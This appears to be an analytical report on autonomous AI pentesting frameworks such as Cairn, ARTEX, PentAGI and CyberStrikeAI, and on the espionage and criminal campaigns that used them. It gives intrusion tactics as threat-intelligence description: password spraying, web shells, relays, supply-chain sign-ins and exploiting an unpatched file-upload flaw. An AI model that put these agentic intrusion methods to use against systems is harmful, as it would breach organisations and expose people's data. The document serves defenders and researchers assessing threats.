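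The public evidence is much stronger for Cairn than for PentAGI. Geller's account of Google's November report describes a case in which Cairn was used, the aerospace campaign, but Cox reports only that hackers use PentAGI. Zorz, citing Google's October report, writes that extortion gangs use frameworks of this class, but this doesn't show which gang used which tool. CISA has observed intruders using both but does not connect either one to a particular incident.

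*Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that by November 23, four security companies had documented Cairn's use in attacks within about two months.

### How Cairn works

Cairn's developer describes it as a general-purpose problem-solving engine that looks for a path from a starting point to a goal "through an unknown state space". A state space is the set of all the situations that could arise along the way. Searching an unknown one is like being in a maze without a map, able to recognise the exit but not knowing the way to it. The developer did not build Cairn specifically for penetration testing, but a company's network looks much the same to an outsider, which may be why Cairn turned out to be good at breaking into networks.

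According to *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), a study by the security company NorForge, each Cairn job is a project with a starting point, called the origin, and a goal. To get from the origin to the goal, the agents alternate between facts, which are things they have discovered, and intents, which are what they have decided to do next. They post every fact on a blackboard that all agents in the project can read. The operator can post hints there too.

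In the furniture retailer's test, the origin might be the supplier portal and the goal a customer's address. "The portal accepts the old password" would be a fact, and "see which pages this account can open" would be an intent. If the tester knew that the loyalty scheme and the portal had once shared passwords, that would be a useful hint.

The model works through a project in a loop. It reviews the confirmed facts, picks one action and runs it, and Cairn records the result as a new fact. The loop ends when the model decides it has met the goal, when it runs out of options, or when the operator stops it. Because the model itself judges success, a project marked as successful does not prove a break-in, and investigators still have to check what the agents reached.

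ARTEX's documentation cites Cairn as a design reference, and ARTEX's shared graph does the same job as Cairn's blackboard. But the published accounts of Cairn describe no hierarchy of planner and workers. Cairn's route grows from the origin one step at a time, as the agents learn more.

Cairn also has a more general purpose than ARTEX, and it relies on the model or the operator for hacking knowledge. One group of attackers added a package of exploitation skills that the public version lacks. A code-sharing site that wanted to ban hacking frameworks would have trouble with Cairn, because much of what makes it dangerous is not in the code its developer publishes.

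The hacking framework Cairn can be confused with CAIRN, a framework Cisco Talos uses to hunt for malware that contains AI. Cox also writes the hacking framework's name in capitals.

### What intruders have done with Cairn

Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) gives the most detailed count. Chinese-speaking attackers ran 25 operations with Cairn against at least 19 organisations in August and September. Zorz's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports that the attackers got into or took data from 10 of them. Seven targets were in the semiconductor and advanced manufacturing supply chain, three worked in defence or defence policy, and four were human rights or civil society groups. Unit 42 believes that one operator or a small team ran all the operations, and assesses with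 moderate confidence that the purpose was to collect intelligence for China-linked interests.

The operator often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal. Some operations lasted 20 minutes and others more than 50 hours. At a standards body, the agents guessed dozens of valid passwords, and the attackers overwrote the document for a ballot that was still open. At a US teachers' union, Cairn logged access to more than a million member records.

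Ten out of 19 is an unusual figure because it includes failures, which Mandiant's cases leave out. Agents with very brief instructions got into a large share of the targets one team chose, and not all of those targets were easy.

The rate is not a reliable guide to organisations in general, though. "Access or data" covers results as different as about 500 user records, exposed by an open registration page, and new administrator accounts at a semiconductor company. Some of the 25 operations were repeat attempts on the same targets. In at least one attack, on a supplier of semiconductor equipment, somebody had given the agents the addresses of its remote-access systems and shared passwords for several sites, so they did not have to find them.

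The attackers seem to have compared models as they went. They ran 13 operations on GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, eight on DeepSeek V4 Flash and four on the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro. When Flash failed against a target, they tried again with Pro, as one would expect of a cost-conscious operator. DeepSeek's Flash models are popular among ARTEX users, but that preference does not extend to every framework, since these attackers used GLM for more of their operations.

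Amazon's threat analysts documented a campaign that began on September 8 and targeted universities in East Asia outside mainland China. The operator gave Cairn a list of addresses and the goal of gaining control of a machine. At one university, Cairn's agents spent about 16 hours trying and failing to get in through a database server that did not require a login. They then collected about 80 real usernames from staff directories, laboratory websites and research papers, and tried more than 30,000 combinations of names and passwords over six hours without success.

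The agents finally got in through a previously unreported flaw in an open-source program that helps analyse medical images with AI. They were writing their own files to the server about 11 minutes after they began examining the program's interface.

According to Amazon, a human operator stepped in for one session, gave the agents a connection into the network of a second university, which ran the same program, and told them to attack other machines there. Amazon's analysts believe the attacker had used the same flaw to get into that network.

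According to CyberInsider, GTIG reported that it had not yet seen pipelines that autonomously find and exploit zero-days from start to finish. GTIG published that report on September 8, the day the university campaign began. Amazon describes something very close to such a pipeline at the first university, where a person chose the addresses but nobody told the agents where to look or what to try next.

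Unit 42, by contrast, found only familiar weaknesses in its 25 operations, such as default passwords and old flaws that the victims had not patched. It concluded that autonomous AI had increased the volume and coverage of attacks but not their complexity. The two findings are compatible, because the flaw in the medical program was new but of a well-known type, in which a program fails to check where a visitor's file will end up. An agent that tries every possible way in for a day will sometimes find an old kind of mistake where nobody has looked. This is much more likely in a small open-source program on a university server than in a heavily tested product.

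Criminals use Cairn too. NorForge found more than 20 Cairn consoles open to the internet that it judged likely to be malicious, all apparently run for profit. The busiest group used Chinese and ran more than 1,100 attack projects from 14 consoles. It mostly wanted lasting access to online shops and payment systems in the United States, Japan and Australia. Snorre thinks this group also automated the choice of targets. One typical task listed a batch of shopping sites in four countries, with their traffic and a note that a program had confirmed each site accepted orders.

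The number of victims is less certain than the number of projects. Arghire (2026) reports "over 100" in the headline of *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* but "hundreds of organizations" in the summary, and attributes the activity to at least three groups. A project is only an attempt, and a group may start several against the same shop, so 1,100 projects could fit either figure.

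NorForge saw no obvious state-sponsored activity on the open consoles, and Snorre assumed that such groups know how to secure theirs. Unit 42's findings, published less than a month later, suggest that spies were using Cairn at the time. Amazon discovered the university campaign through a Cairn installation that anyone could open without a password. Snorre's sample may therefore reflect which consoles were open that week more than who uses the tool.

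### PentAGI

PentAGI was an established testing tool before ARTEX existed. It has more than 14,700 stars on GitHub, which users give to projects they like or want to follow, according to AppSec Santa, a site that compares security software. The FBI estimated that ARTEX had 1,500 to 2,000 stars ten weeks after its release.

PentAGI coordinates four sub-agents and runs them in Docker, software that keeps programs in containers separated from the rest of the machine. This mainly protects the operator, because if an agent downloads something harmful or runs a destructive command by mistake, the damage should stay inside the container. Docker does little to protect the target, because the agents still need to connect to the systems they are testing.

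The operator follows the agents' work on a web page, which Cisco Talos says includes a graph of the whole attack chain. The closest equivalent in ARTEX is the shared graph. Such a display can help a tester explain to a client how one weakness led to another, or help an intruder see which of several attacks deserves attention.

PentAGI resembles ARTEX in its purpose and in how its operator supervises it. According to the published descriptions, they differ mostly in how they organise their agents, with four sub-agents in PentAGI and a planner and its workers in ARTEX. The choice of model may matter more than how the agents are organised, but the investigations of real attacks contain no direct comparison.

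No published case shows what intruders achieve with PentAGI in the detail that exists for Cairn. Talos found hundreds of PentAGI consoles reachable from the internet, but a console looks the same whether a hired tester or a criminal runs it. NorForge had the same problem with Cairn, where many of the open consoles seemed to belong to legitimate testers who were unwittingly exposing their clients' weaknesses. It is reasonable to believe that intruders use PentAGI because Google and CISA say so, and both are in a position to know. How often intruders use it, and how well it works for them, is unknown.

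### Three other ways to direct the agents

HexStrike AI connects to programs that support MCP, such as Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code and the code editor VS Code. An operator can therefore direct it from software that programmers already use every day, so it doesn't need its own console. Unlike ARTEX, where the operator adds outside tools to the framework, HexStrike AI lets the operator add hacking tools to an ordinary assistant, whose model controls how they are used.

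CyberStrikeAI divides the work among far more agents, 44 in all. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers research by the security company TrendAI on three campaigns, one of which used CyberStrikeAI. The operator of such a system directs the agents as a group, and the software manages them individually. The number is less impressive than it sounds because an agent may be little more than a set of instructions for one kind of task, and one model can run all of them.

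*AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research by CrowdStrike and Kaspersky into attackers who used ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI. Investigators have also documented the use of CyberStrikeAI in an intrusion at an internet provider. The Chinese security company ThreatBook has since discontinued the tool, though independent forks remain, according to *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It* (The Hacker News, 2026).

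Hephaestus is a command-line tool with no graphical display, and its operator can control it entirely through the messaging app Telegram. Someone could start an attack from a phone and read the results there, so an investigator may not find an open console.

Talos cites Hephaestus as an example of frameworks that automate the whole chain of attack. These frameworks combine free security tools with commercial services that map the internet, sell leaked passwords, get past CAPTCHAs, or make traffic appear to come from private homes. Criminals could rent these services before AI agents existed, but an agent can now decide when to use each one, so the operator doesn't have to move results between them by hand.

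### What a list of packages can show

RuntimeWire's list has 18 entries. Its web address still contains the number 17, so RuntimeWire probably added one after first publishing the page. RuntimeWire includes a package called CyberStrike but notes that Google did not name it in its report, so being on the list does not mean that Google saw a package in an attack.

The similar names and RuntimeWire's remark about Google are not enough to show that CyberStrike is the same project as CyberStrikeAI, which Google named in November. The spelling doesn't help, since CISA writes "Cyber Strike AI". *When AI Becomes the Attacker*, an analysis by the security company Resecurity, also lists a "CyberStrike" among autonomous offensive agents, but two independent projects could easily choose such an obvious name. Until someone compares the code or the developers, attacks with CyberStrikeAI should not count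 against CyberStrike.

Lists of this kind vary with the compiler's purpose. The consultancy Wavestone surveys the market, and its *Agentic AI for Offensive Security* gives Strix, Shannon, PentAGI, PentestGPT and PentestAgent as examples of open-source projects, and XBOW and NodeZero as examples of commercial products. Resecurity's examples include Strix, XBOW, PentAGI, PentestGPT, Nebula and T3MP3ST. CISA based its list on incidents, and only PentAGI of its five frameworks is clearly among the examples that Wavestone and Resecurity give, so the tools that testers discuss are not necessarily the ones that intruders choose.

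A tool's ability is also little indication of whether people misuse it. AppSec Santa reports that XBOW's agent reached first place on the global leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform through which companies invite outsiders to report flaws, with more than 1,060 validated submissions. That is strong evidence that XBOW can find weaknesses, but all of it comes from authorised work. PentestGPT was much more limited. When a team at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore released it in late 2023, a person had to enter every command. It belongs in a history of these tools, but readers would learn little about attacks in 2026 from seeing it on a list of dangerous software.

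### Three grades of evidence

A claim that criminals use a package can rest on three quite different kinds of evidence.

The weakest grade is that the software could be misused. This is true of every penetration-testing tool, so a company that banned every package in this grade would mostly take tools away from its own testers.

Evidence that attackers have the software is stronger. In September, the security company Gambit Security recovered a server that criminals had used to prepare attacks on online marketplaces. According to Snorre, Gambit found that they had used Hermes, Strix and Cairn, three programs for running AI agents. This shows that the criminals had chosen these tools, but not which of them, if any, got them into a marketplace. General statements that attackers use a tool also belong in this grade if they don't identify an attack. CISA's statement about PentAGI and HexStrike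 AI is better evidence than a copy on a server because it concerns use in intrusions, but it gives outsiders no specific incident to examine.

The strongest evidence ties the software to a documented intrusion. An investigator describes the target and what happened there, and has records of the agents' work, such as the operator's instructions or the framework's log. Unit 42's and Amazon's accounts of Cairn provide this kind of evidence. A defender can use such an account to learn which weakness the agents used to get in and check for it.

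The table applies these grades to 14 packages that the investigators and surveys above name. It is not a copy of RuntimeWire's 18.

| Package | Purpose or type | Evidence of criminal use |
|---|---|---|
| **Tied to a documented intrusion** | | |
| ARTEX | Authorised security testing | Theft of data from South Korean financial institutions (FBI) |
| Cairn | General problem solving | Access or data at 10 organisations (Unit 42); a university server (Amazon) |
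| CyberStrikeAI | Penetration testing | Intrusion at an internet provider; operations against targets in Japan (TrendAI) |
| **Attackers have it** | | |
| PentAGI | Penetration testing | Named by CISA and Google |
| HexStrike AI | Penetration testing | Named by CISA |
| Hephaestus | Penetration testing | Automated attacks, no victim named (Cisco Talos) |
| Strix | Offensive security testing | Criminals' server (Gambit Security) |
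| Hermes | Running AI agents | Criminals' server (Gambit Security) |
| **Could be misused** | | |
| PentestGPT | Penetration testing | None cited |
| PentestAgent | Offensive security testing | None cited |
| Shannon | Offensive security testing | None cited |
| Nebula | Offensive security agent | None cited |
| T3MP3ST | Offensive security agent | None cited |
| CyberStrike | Offensive security agent | None, unless it is CyberStrikeAI |

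A package's grade depends partly on how carelessly people run it. NorForge reported that most of the AI hacking consoles it found required a login, and that Cairn was apparently among the most neglected. Researchers could read the instructions and results on the open consoles, so Cairn has an unusually full record. A group that directs Hephaestus through Telegram, or keeps PentAGI behind a password, leaves researchers much less to find. PentAGI may therefore be doing as much damage as Cairn without any published cases, so its lower grade doesn't show defenders that it is safer.

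## Campaigns reported by other investigators

The fullest public accounts of ARTEX attacks come from CrowdStrike and Microsoft, whose products monitor many organisations' systems. Both companies can see failed attempts as well as break-ins, so they report very large numbers of targets. They give much smaller numbers for breached organisations, or none at all, and press reports often don't distinguish between organisations that were targeted and those that were breached.

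### VAPOR PANDA

CrowdStrike obtained transcripts of the agents' work from an exposed ARTEX server belonging to VAPOR PANDA, a Chinese espionage group. CrowdStrike first identified the group in February 2021, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). The group's ARTEX campaign began on October 17, 2026, and targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. Kapko (2026) noted in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* that the campaign was still active on October 30, the day after CrowdStrike's report.

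Most targets were foreign ministries and other government bodies. In one European country that CrowdStrike did not name, the group targeted the foreign ministry, the presidency, the prime minister's office, and defence, justice, finance and intelligence bodies. It also targeted telecommunications providers in the United States, Belgium and the Philippines. A single engagement covered 19 American organisations, including drug makers, chip companies and firms in the nuclear sector.

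More than 200 targets in 11 days is an average of at least 18 a day. The pace was probably uneven, because an operator can give the agents a list of 19 organisations and start on all of them at once. The average is also weak evidence of how many attacks succeeded, since an organisation may count as a target after only a few password guesses.

| Organisations | Number | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
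| Targeted | More than 200 | At least 18 |
| Breached, either confirmed or with moderate confidence | About 140 | About 13 |
| Breached, with confirmed activity afterwards | 9 | Fewer than 1 |

CrowdStrike confirmed that the group broke into nine organisations and was active inside them. The group installed a backdoor called BLOODALCHEMY, tried passwords on other accounts and explored the networks. According to Bot Mutiny, CrowdStrike described extensive intrusions at two Latin American foreign ministries and the compromise of an interior ministry in the Middle East. CrowdStrike also saw the group guessing passwords or scanning for credentials at 12 or more other organisations.

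The number in the middle row comes from CrowdStrike's comments to the news site CyberScoop. CrowdStrike said about 70% of the targets were either confirmed as compromised or showed evidence that gave it moderate confidence in a successful intrusion. Kapko's headline gave the figure as 140 compromised targets, without noting that some were unconfirmed.

The counts of nine and 140 can both be right. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CyberScoop how cheaply the group could attack organisations in bulk and leave a web shell, a small program that lets an intruder come back, on each one's server. Until someone uses the web shell, there is a breach but no later activity to confirm. About 130 organisations would be in this or a similar position, and the published accounts don't separate the confirmed breaches among them from the probable ones. The success rate is therefore somewhere between less than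 5% and about 70%, too wide a range to compare with the ten out of 19 that Unit 42 found for Cairn.

Meyers also said that in 15 years of tracking intruders who type their own commands, CrowdStrike had typically seen up to 40 commands an hour, while with ARTEX it could see more than 1,500. Kapko also reports requests as often as every ten seconds, or 360 an hour. The two rates presumably measure different things. One request to a model might lead to several commands, or the higher rate might cover several agents at once.

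An agent that sends 38 times as many commands doesn't necessarily do 38 times as much work, because it may try five commands and read the results where a skilled intruder might know which one to use. The extra commands require few resources from the attacker. They matter more to defenders, who have more activity to notice but less time to respond to it.

### What 1.4 billion tokens measure

The planning agents in a single intrusion used about 1.4 billion input tokens, according to a CrowdStrike report quoted by The Hacker News. Input tokens are the text a model reads, and a planning agent rereads much of the same material with every request.

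Assuming each planning request contained 100,000 tokens, the agents would have made 14,000 requests. At one request every ten seconds, this would have taken about 39 hours. In this way, an intrusion can use a billion tokens without the agents reading a billion words of new material.

The token count is a rough measure of effort. It doesn't measure stolen data or progress, since a planner that makes no progress all day uses as many tokens as one that does. It also excludes everything the worker agents read.

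CrowdStrike inferred that the whole operation used far more, which must be true if the group worked seriously on even a few other organisations. Multiplying 1.4 billion by 200 would greatly overstate the total, because the group probably examined many targets only briefly, and a company choosing one intrusion to describe is likely to choose a striking one.

### What the VAPOR PANDA operator contributed

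The operator's instructions in the transcripts carry timestamps in China's time zone, according to Trent. The operator told the agents when to write a web shell, when to extract administrators' passwords and when to check which machines had security software. The agents did the work in between, including finding another route when one failed.

The Hacker News reports that in one intrusion, the agents were given a set of authentication keys that the victim had not changed since 2022. They used the keys to read mailboxes, and in one user's sent mail they found settings for the organisation's virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff connect from outside. They combined these settings with a VPN key that apparently came from an email leak in May 2024.

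An attacker without those old keys could not have used the same route, however good the agents were. VAPOR PANDA is weak evidence for the FBI's warning that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run sophisticated campaigns, because the group had more than five years of experience and, at least in this case, material from earlier thefts.

The campaign suggests that ARTEX helps an experienced group do more of what it already did. CrowdStrike concluded that the framework let a small team pursue more targets than it could by hand, without changing its basic mission of gaining access. But the group did widen its choice of targets, having previously concentrated on governments, think tanks and the energy sector, according to KIberblick.

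CrowdStrike usually learns about attacks from machines that run its software, but in this campaign the operator told the agents to look for machines that didn't. The transcripts partly fill this gap because they record the agents' work wherever it took place. However, they come from a single server, and other servers may have been running parts of the same campaign.

Meyers said VAPOR PANDA was the first state-backed group CrowdStrike had seen use agents at such a scale. Microsoft had already reported that another Chinese group was using ARTEX against hundreds of organisations.

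### The attacks on South Korean financial institutions

The South Korean attacks brought ARTEX to wide attention. On October 7, CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) described a campaign in which an intruder had taken data from financial institutions. CrowdStrike had found some of the servers and other systems the intruder used for the attacks, but could not say whose they were. Coker's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reported that the intruder spoke Chinese and used ARTEX together with Anthropic's Claude.

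The best account of how this operator worked comes from Seongsu Park, a researcher at the security company Zscaler. According to IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026), Park examined the operator's workspace, including prompts written between August 4 and October 4. The first prompt dates from nine days after ARTEX's release, and the last from three days before CrowdStrike published its findings.

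Besides ARTEX, the operator's workspace contained Claude Code, OpenAI's coding assistant Codex, and Grok. The operator had DeepSeek make a first pass over a target, then had GLM, a model from a different company, review the work for gaps. This is a sensible precaution because one agent's mistake can mislead the others. A second model may catch what the first missed, especially if the two tend to make different mistakes.

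The operator's work therefore included choosing the tools, dividing tasks between models and having one model check another. The agents did the reconnaissance and at least some of the attacking, but it is much harder to tell which program carried out a particular theft. The FBI and the press describe these as ARTEX attacks, after the most unusual tool in the workspace, but an ordinary coding assistant may have done some of the important steps.

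The FBI's figure of about 67,000 people is the clearest count of harm in any of the three campaigns, because it counts people whose data intruders took rather than systems they tried to enter. It doesn't show how many institutions the operator breached, since the data could have come from one customer database or a dozen smaller ones.

The operator was interested in targets well beyond South Korea. Park found references to targets in 19 countries and territories, and Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* that the targets spanned dozens of industries. A reference in a prompt is weaker evidence of an attack than a failed login in a victim's records, because an operator may ask about an organisation and never attack it.

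The evidence for this campaign is in one way stronger than for VAPOR PANDA, because two competitors, CrowdStrike and Zscaler, each published their own findings about the operator. Their agreement would be weaker evidence if both had worked from the same exposed files.

Neither company has shown that the operator worked for a government. The FBI describes the attacks as financially motivated, and a "Chinese-speaking" operator could be from many countries. Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, denied knowledge of the attacks. Microsoft has not linked this operator to the group behind the ConnectWise compromise.

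### Storm-3358 and the other groups Microsoft names

A month later, on November 6, Microsoft reported more attacks on the same industry in *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026). It said that a financially motivated group, Storm-3358, began using ARTEX against financial organisations in October. Jones (2026), in *Financially motivated threat cluster uses AI-enabled tools against banking sector*, calls the campaign the latest in a wave of such attacks. A threat cluster is a set of attacks that analysts believe are related, even if they don't know who is responsible.

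No investigator has connected Storm-3358 to the South Korean operator, so it is safer to count them separately. They share a motive, a target industry and a tool, but many criminals want money from banks, and anyone could download ARTEX. The dates also don't fit especially well. The South Korean attacks came to light in late September, before Microsoft's start date for Storm-3358, and Park's prompt histories end on October 4.

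Microsoft's later post about ARTEX lists six groups: Salt Typhoon, Crystal Typhoon, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Storm-0940 and Storm-3358. Microsoft uses "Typhoon" for Chinese groups, "Sleet" for North Korean groups, and "Storm" as a temporary name for groups it is still learning about. The inclusion of North Korean groups means that people outside the Chinese-speaking world were using ARTEX by late November. Other companies have their own names for many of the same groups, so adding Microsoft's six to CrowdStrike's list could count the same group twice.

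### The ConnectWise compromise

ConnectWise makes software that companies use to manage their computer systems. Its Cloud Backup service copies customers' data from Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, so it needs permission to read that data. Each customer's part of Microsoft 365 is called a tenant. The backup application uses its own credentials to sign in to the tenants that have approved it. An intruder who steals those credentials can sign in as the application, without any employee's password. This is a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder breaks into a supplier to reach its customers.

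Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state that has been active since 2021 and usually steals data. The group had been using ARTEX against hundreds of organisations since at least September, according to Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), as quoted in the press.

Before the ConnectWise attack, Storm-0940 used a much cruder method, password spraying, which means trying likely passwords on many accounts. From October 10 to 14, it made more than 151,000 login attempts on 327 accounts in eight organisations, all of which failed (Kapko, 2026, *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*).

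Greig adds that nearly 98% of the responses were lockouts. Several wrong passwords lock an account for a while, but the software kept trying. The lockouts, an ordinary security setting, made this part of the campaign almost useless despite its speed. If the percentage applies to the whole total, only about 3,000 of the attempts tested a password, or around nine per account.

On October 15, reports emerged that somebody was abusing ConnectWise's backup application. Storm-0940 had gained control of several of the application's identities and was using ARTEX to sign in to customers' tenants. ConnectWise shut down some of its services on October 17 and began restoring them on October 21, the day Microsoft named the group.

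### How many customers did the intruders get into?

Microsoft wrote that Storm-0940 used ARTEX to "reach" more than 2,250 tenants, which could mean anything from a rejected login to a full compromise. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* describes the activity as attempted sign-ins. The FBI wrote three weeks later that the compromise "enabled access to" more than 2,250 tenants, which suggests that all of them were breached.

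Microsoft did not say how many customers Storm-0940 had compromised, and it noted that even a successful sign-in doesn't prove that the intruders read or stole anything. It found evidence of further activity in "multiple" customers' environments. *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) likewise reports privileged access to only some environments. So the number of serious breaches could be a handful or several hundred.

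Microsoft also said that the group reached the 2,250 tenants at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute. Microsoft gave the same figure for the peak rate of failed logins in the password spraying, which involved different accounts and a different method. Either the two attacks happened to peak at the same rate, or Microsoft's report combined the number of tenants from one attack with the speed of the other.

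Even the password spraying averaged only about 26 attempts a minute, far below the peak of 2,900. The group made 151,000 attempts over four days, which would have taken only 52 minutes at the peak rate. A conventional script could manage either rate, so the speed of the login attempts is not what makes this an AI attack.

After the sign-ins, the agents in some tenants looked around, changed the credentials of applications so that the intruders could return, and altered accounts, groups and administrator roles. These actions depend on each customer's setup, so a script written for one tenant may fail in another, while an agent can adjust to what it finds. Microsoft reported that in several attacks the group went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, though most of its attempts failed.

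The role people played in the ConnectWise attack is less clear than in VAPOR PANDA's campaign, because Microsoft's evidence did not come from transcripts of an operator's instructions. Somebody chose a backup company whose application could access thousands of tenants, and that choice affected the attack's scale more than any agent's skill did. The press accounts do not explain how the group obtained the application's credentials or whether agents helped. IntelFusions notes that Storm-0940 had been adding credentials to existing applications for years.

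### How Microsoft identified Storm-0940

The attribution rests largely on internet addresses. One address that ConnectWise published on October 16 was also used in the password spraying, and others came from the same range. This is good evidence that one group carried out both attacks, since they happened within days of each other. The evidence would be weaker if the attacks had been months apart, because providers rent the same address to one customer after another.

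A matching address doesn't show who was using the machine or which software was running. To identify the user, Microsoft relied on its own records of Storm-0940, which outsiders cannot check. Kapko and Greig both explain how Microsoft connected the two attacks, but not how it recognised ARTEX.

Microsoft had unusually good records of this attack because the intruders signed in to its own service. It also had an interest in how people understood the attack, and it stressed that the attack did not begin with a compromise of its systems. Other companies support parts of Microsoft's account. The security firm Huntress documented the abuse of the backup application before Microsoft named a culprit.

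Wiz, a cloud security company, found that an attacker using ARTEX had spent October trying to get into several other software suppliers, according to IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026). The attacker's infrastructure and methods overlapped with Storm-0940's, which supports a connection but doesn't prove that the same people were responsible. The agent first downloaded the code that a supplier's website sends to every visitor, along with any technical documentation it could find, and then looked for ways around the login and into customers' data. These attempts fit the idea that the group was searching for another supplier like ConnectWise.

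### The breach of a US intelligence system

After October, ARTEX became an easy explanation for almost any large breach. On November 29, YAC News ran a headline about hackers getting into an intelligence system of the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The headline did not mention ARTEX, and its placement above an article about copies of ARTEX is not evidence that the two stories are related, though a reader could easily connect them.

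The named investigators offer no support for a link in the campaigns described here. CrowdStrike lists intelligence bodies in a European country among VAPOR PANDA's targets, but the American organisations it lists are companies, think tanks and telecommunications providers. The FBI's November 13 alert singled out the South Korean attacks and the ConnectWise compromise. CISA's alert refers to incidents in federal civilian agencies, which is too general to identify a breach at the CIA.

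The link to ARTEX is unproven, but the lack of public evidence doesn't rule it out, because an intelligence agency might keep such evidence secret. An investigator could support the link with records from the attacker's server, as CrowdStrike did for VAPOR PANDA, or with traces of the framework on the agency's machines. Matching internet addresses could help identify the group but would not show that it used ARTEX in this case.

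Even an official who blamed "ARTEX" would need to specify the program, because people now use the name for the whole class of frameworks. Investigators looking only for traces of ARTEX might miss the intruders if they had used Cairn.

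## How fast single intrusions ran

Google and the FBI both describe intruders using these frameworks as working at machine speed. Testing this requires timestamped records, and the most detailed public timeline of a single intrusion comes from an internet provider that Microsoft did not name. Maniath and Jasmin (2026) published Microsoft's account, *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems*, on December 1. The attack involved CyberStrikeAI, the testing platform that ThreatBook discontinued in late November.

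### Thirteen minutes at an internet provider

The timeline starts with the first command that investigators recovered. By then the intruder could already run commands on one of the provider's internet-facing servers through a custom web application. The intruder used the first few commands to check what kind of machine it was and what the application's account could do there. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), the intruder then concentrated on the parts of the application that handle database access rather than surveying the whole machine. This was a good choice because an application that looks up customers must be able to log in to the database.

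**At about minute 7**, the intruder began using the application's own credentials to query subscriber records on another machine. The records contained names, addresses, telephone numbers, account identifiers, and connection and equipment details. The intruder read how the database was organised, counted records and took samples before combining details from several services. A complete theft would have taken longer than seven minutes.

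**By minute 13**, the intruder had placed web shells on three more servers. After reading the first server's settings to learn which other applications it was connected to, the intruder found one that accepted uploaded files. The same route worked on several servers, so the second and third needed little new investigation.

**Some minutes later**, the intruder tried and failed to connect directly from the compromised servers to a machine outside the provider's network. The intruder then found a server that could reach the outside and set it up as a relay to pass on traffic for the others.

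**Within a few hours.** The provider's defenders contained the intrusion.

Microsoft measured the 7 and 13 minutes from the first recovered command. It measured the "few hours" from the first recovered contact with the attacker's console to containment, according to a passage of its report quoted in Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026). The first command and the first contact may not have happened at the same moment, so subtracting 13 minutes from the total may not give the time the intruder had left after reaching the third server.

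The seven minutes start at the first recovered command, so the real time to the subscriber records was longer if the intruder ran earlier commands that left no trace. Microsoft also says that its timings leave out any preparation. Somebody first had to find the weakness in the provider's web application, which could have taken minutes or weeks. The application was custom-made, so there was probably no published description of the flaw to look up.

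### How much of this was the AI's work

Microsoft connected the attack to CyberStrikeAI because the provider's compromised servers had communicated with an internet address where a CyberStrikeAI console was running at the time. That is good evidence that the intruder had the framework, but Microsoft acknowledged that it doesn't show how the operator and the AI divided the work.

The intruder's response to failure is more revealing. After failed logins, the intruder changed the account, the service name or the route and tried again. When a database test got no useful answer, the intruder raised the time allowed for a reply from six seconds to eight. The intruder also repaired a program that had trouble reading a list of addresses, and tested another on a simulated reply before using it. A skilled person could do any of this, but one person would find it much harder to do it all at this pace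 while also copying data and setting up relays.

Microsoft concluded that AI had sped up this cycle of trying, failing and adjusting, but that the evidence did not establish full autonomy, according to ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026). Decipher writes that the operation set up its relay "autonomously", which is a stronger claim than Microsoft made.

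Microsoft saw similar behaviour in seven other intrusions, at organisations including a government body, a national rail operator, a retailer and a university. It could not link them to CyberStrikeAI or to a single operator. The published times all come from the intrusion at the internet provider, which may have been an unusually easy target.

The operator has since replaced the CyberStrikeAI console with a modified copy of ARTEX, renamed Hounded. Microsoft cautions that this alone doesn't connect the attack to other ARTEX activity. The switch does suggest that at least one experienced user considers the two frameworks interchangeable or prefers ARTEX.

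### Commands per hour

Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* reports more than 270 commands in an hour, which works out to an average of at most about 13 seconds between commands.

CrowdStrike's comparison of people and agents also uses commands per hour. It gives 40 for intruders who type their own commands, or one every 90 seconds, and 1,500 for ARTEX, or one every 2.4 seconds. Huntress's figure is nearly seven times CrowdStrike's figure for people and less than a fifth of its figure for ARTEX.

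The comparison supports the claim that ARTEX intrusions are faster than a person typing, but only roughly. The two companies may count commands differently, since a 20-line script could count as one command or 20. CrowdStrike's figure for people is also for intruders typing at a keyboard, while many human intruders save time by running scripts.

An hourly rate also mixes up two things, the speed of each agent and the number of agents:

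commands per hour = number of agents × 3,600 ÷ seconds each agent takes per command

By this formula, 270 commands an hour could come from one agent that takes 13 seconds per command or from four that take 53 seconds each. A rate of 1,500 an hour could come from one agent that takes 2.4 seconds per command or from ten that take 24 seconds each. A single agent running one command at a time would struggle to keep up the 2.4-second pace, because each command has to run and the model has to process the result and generate a reply.

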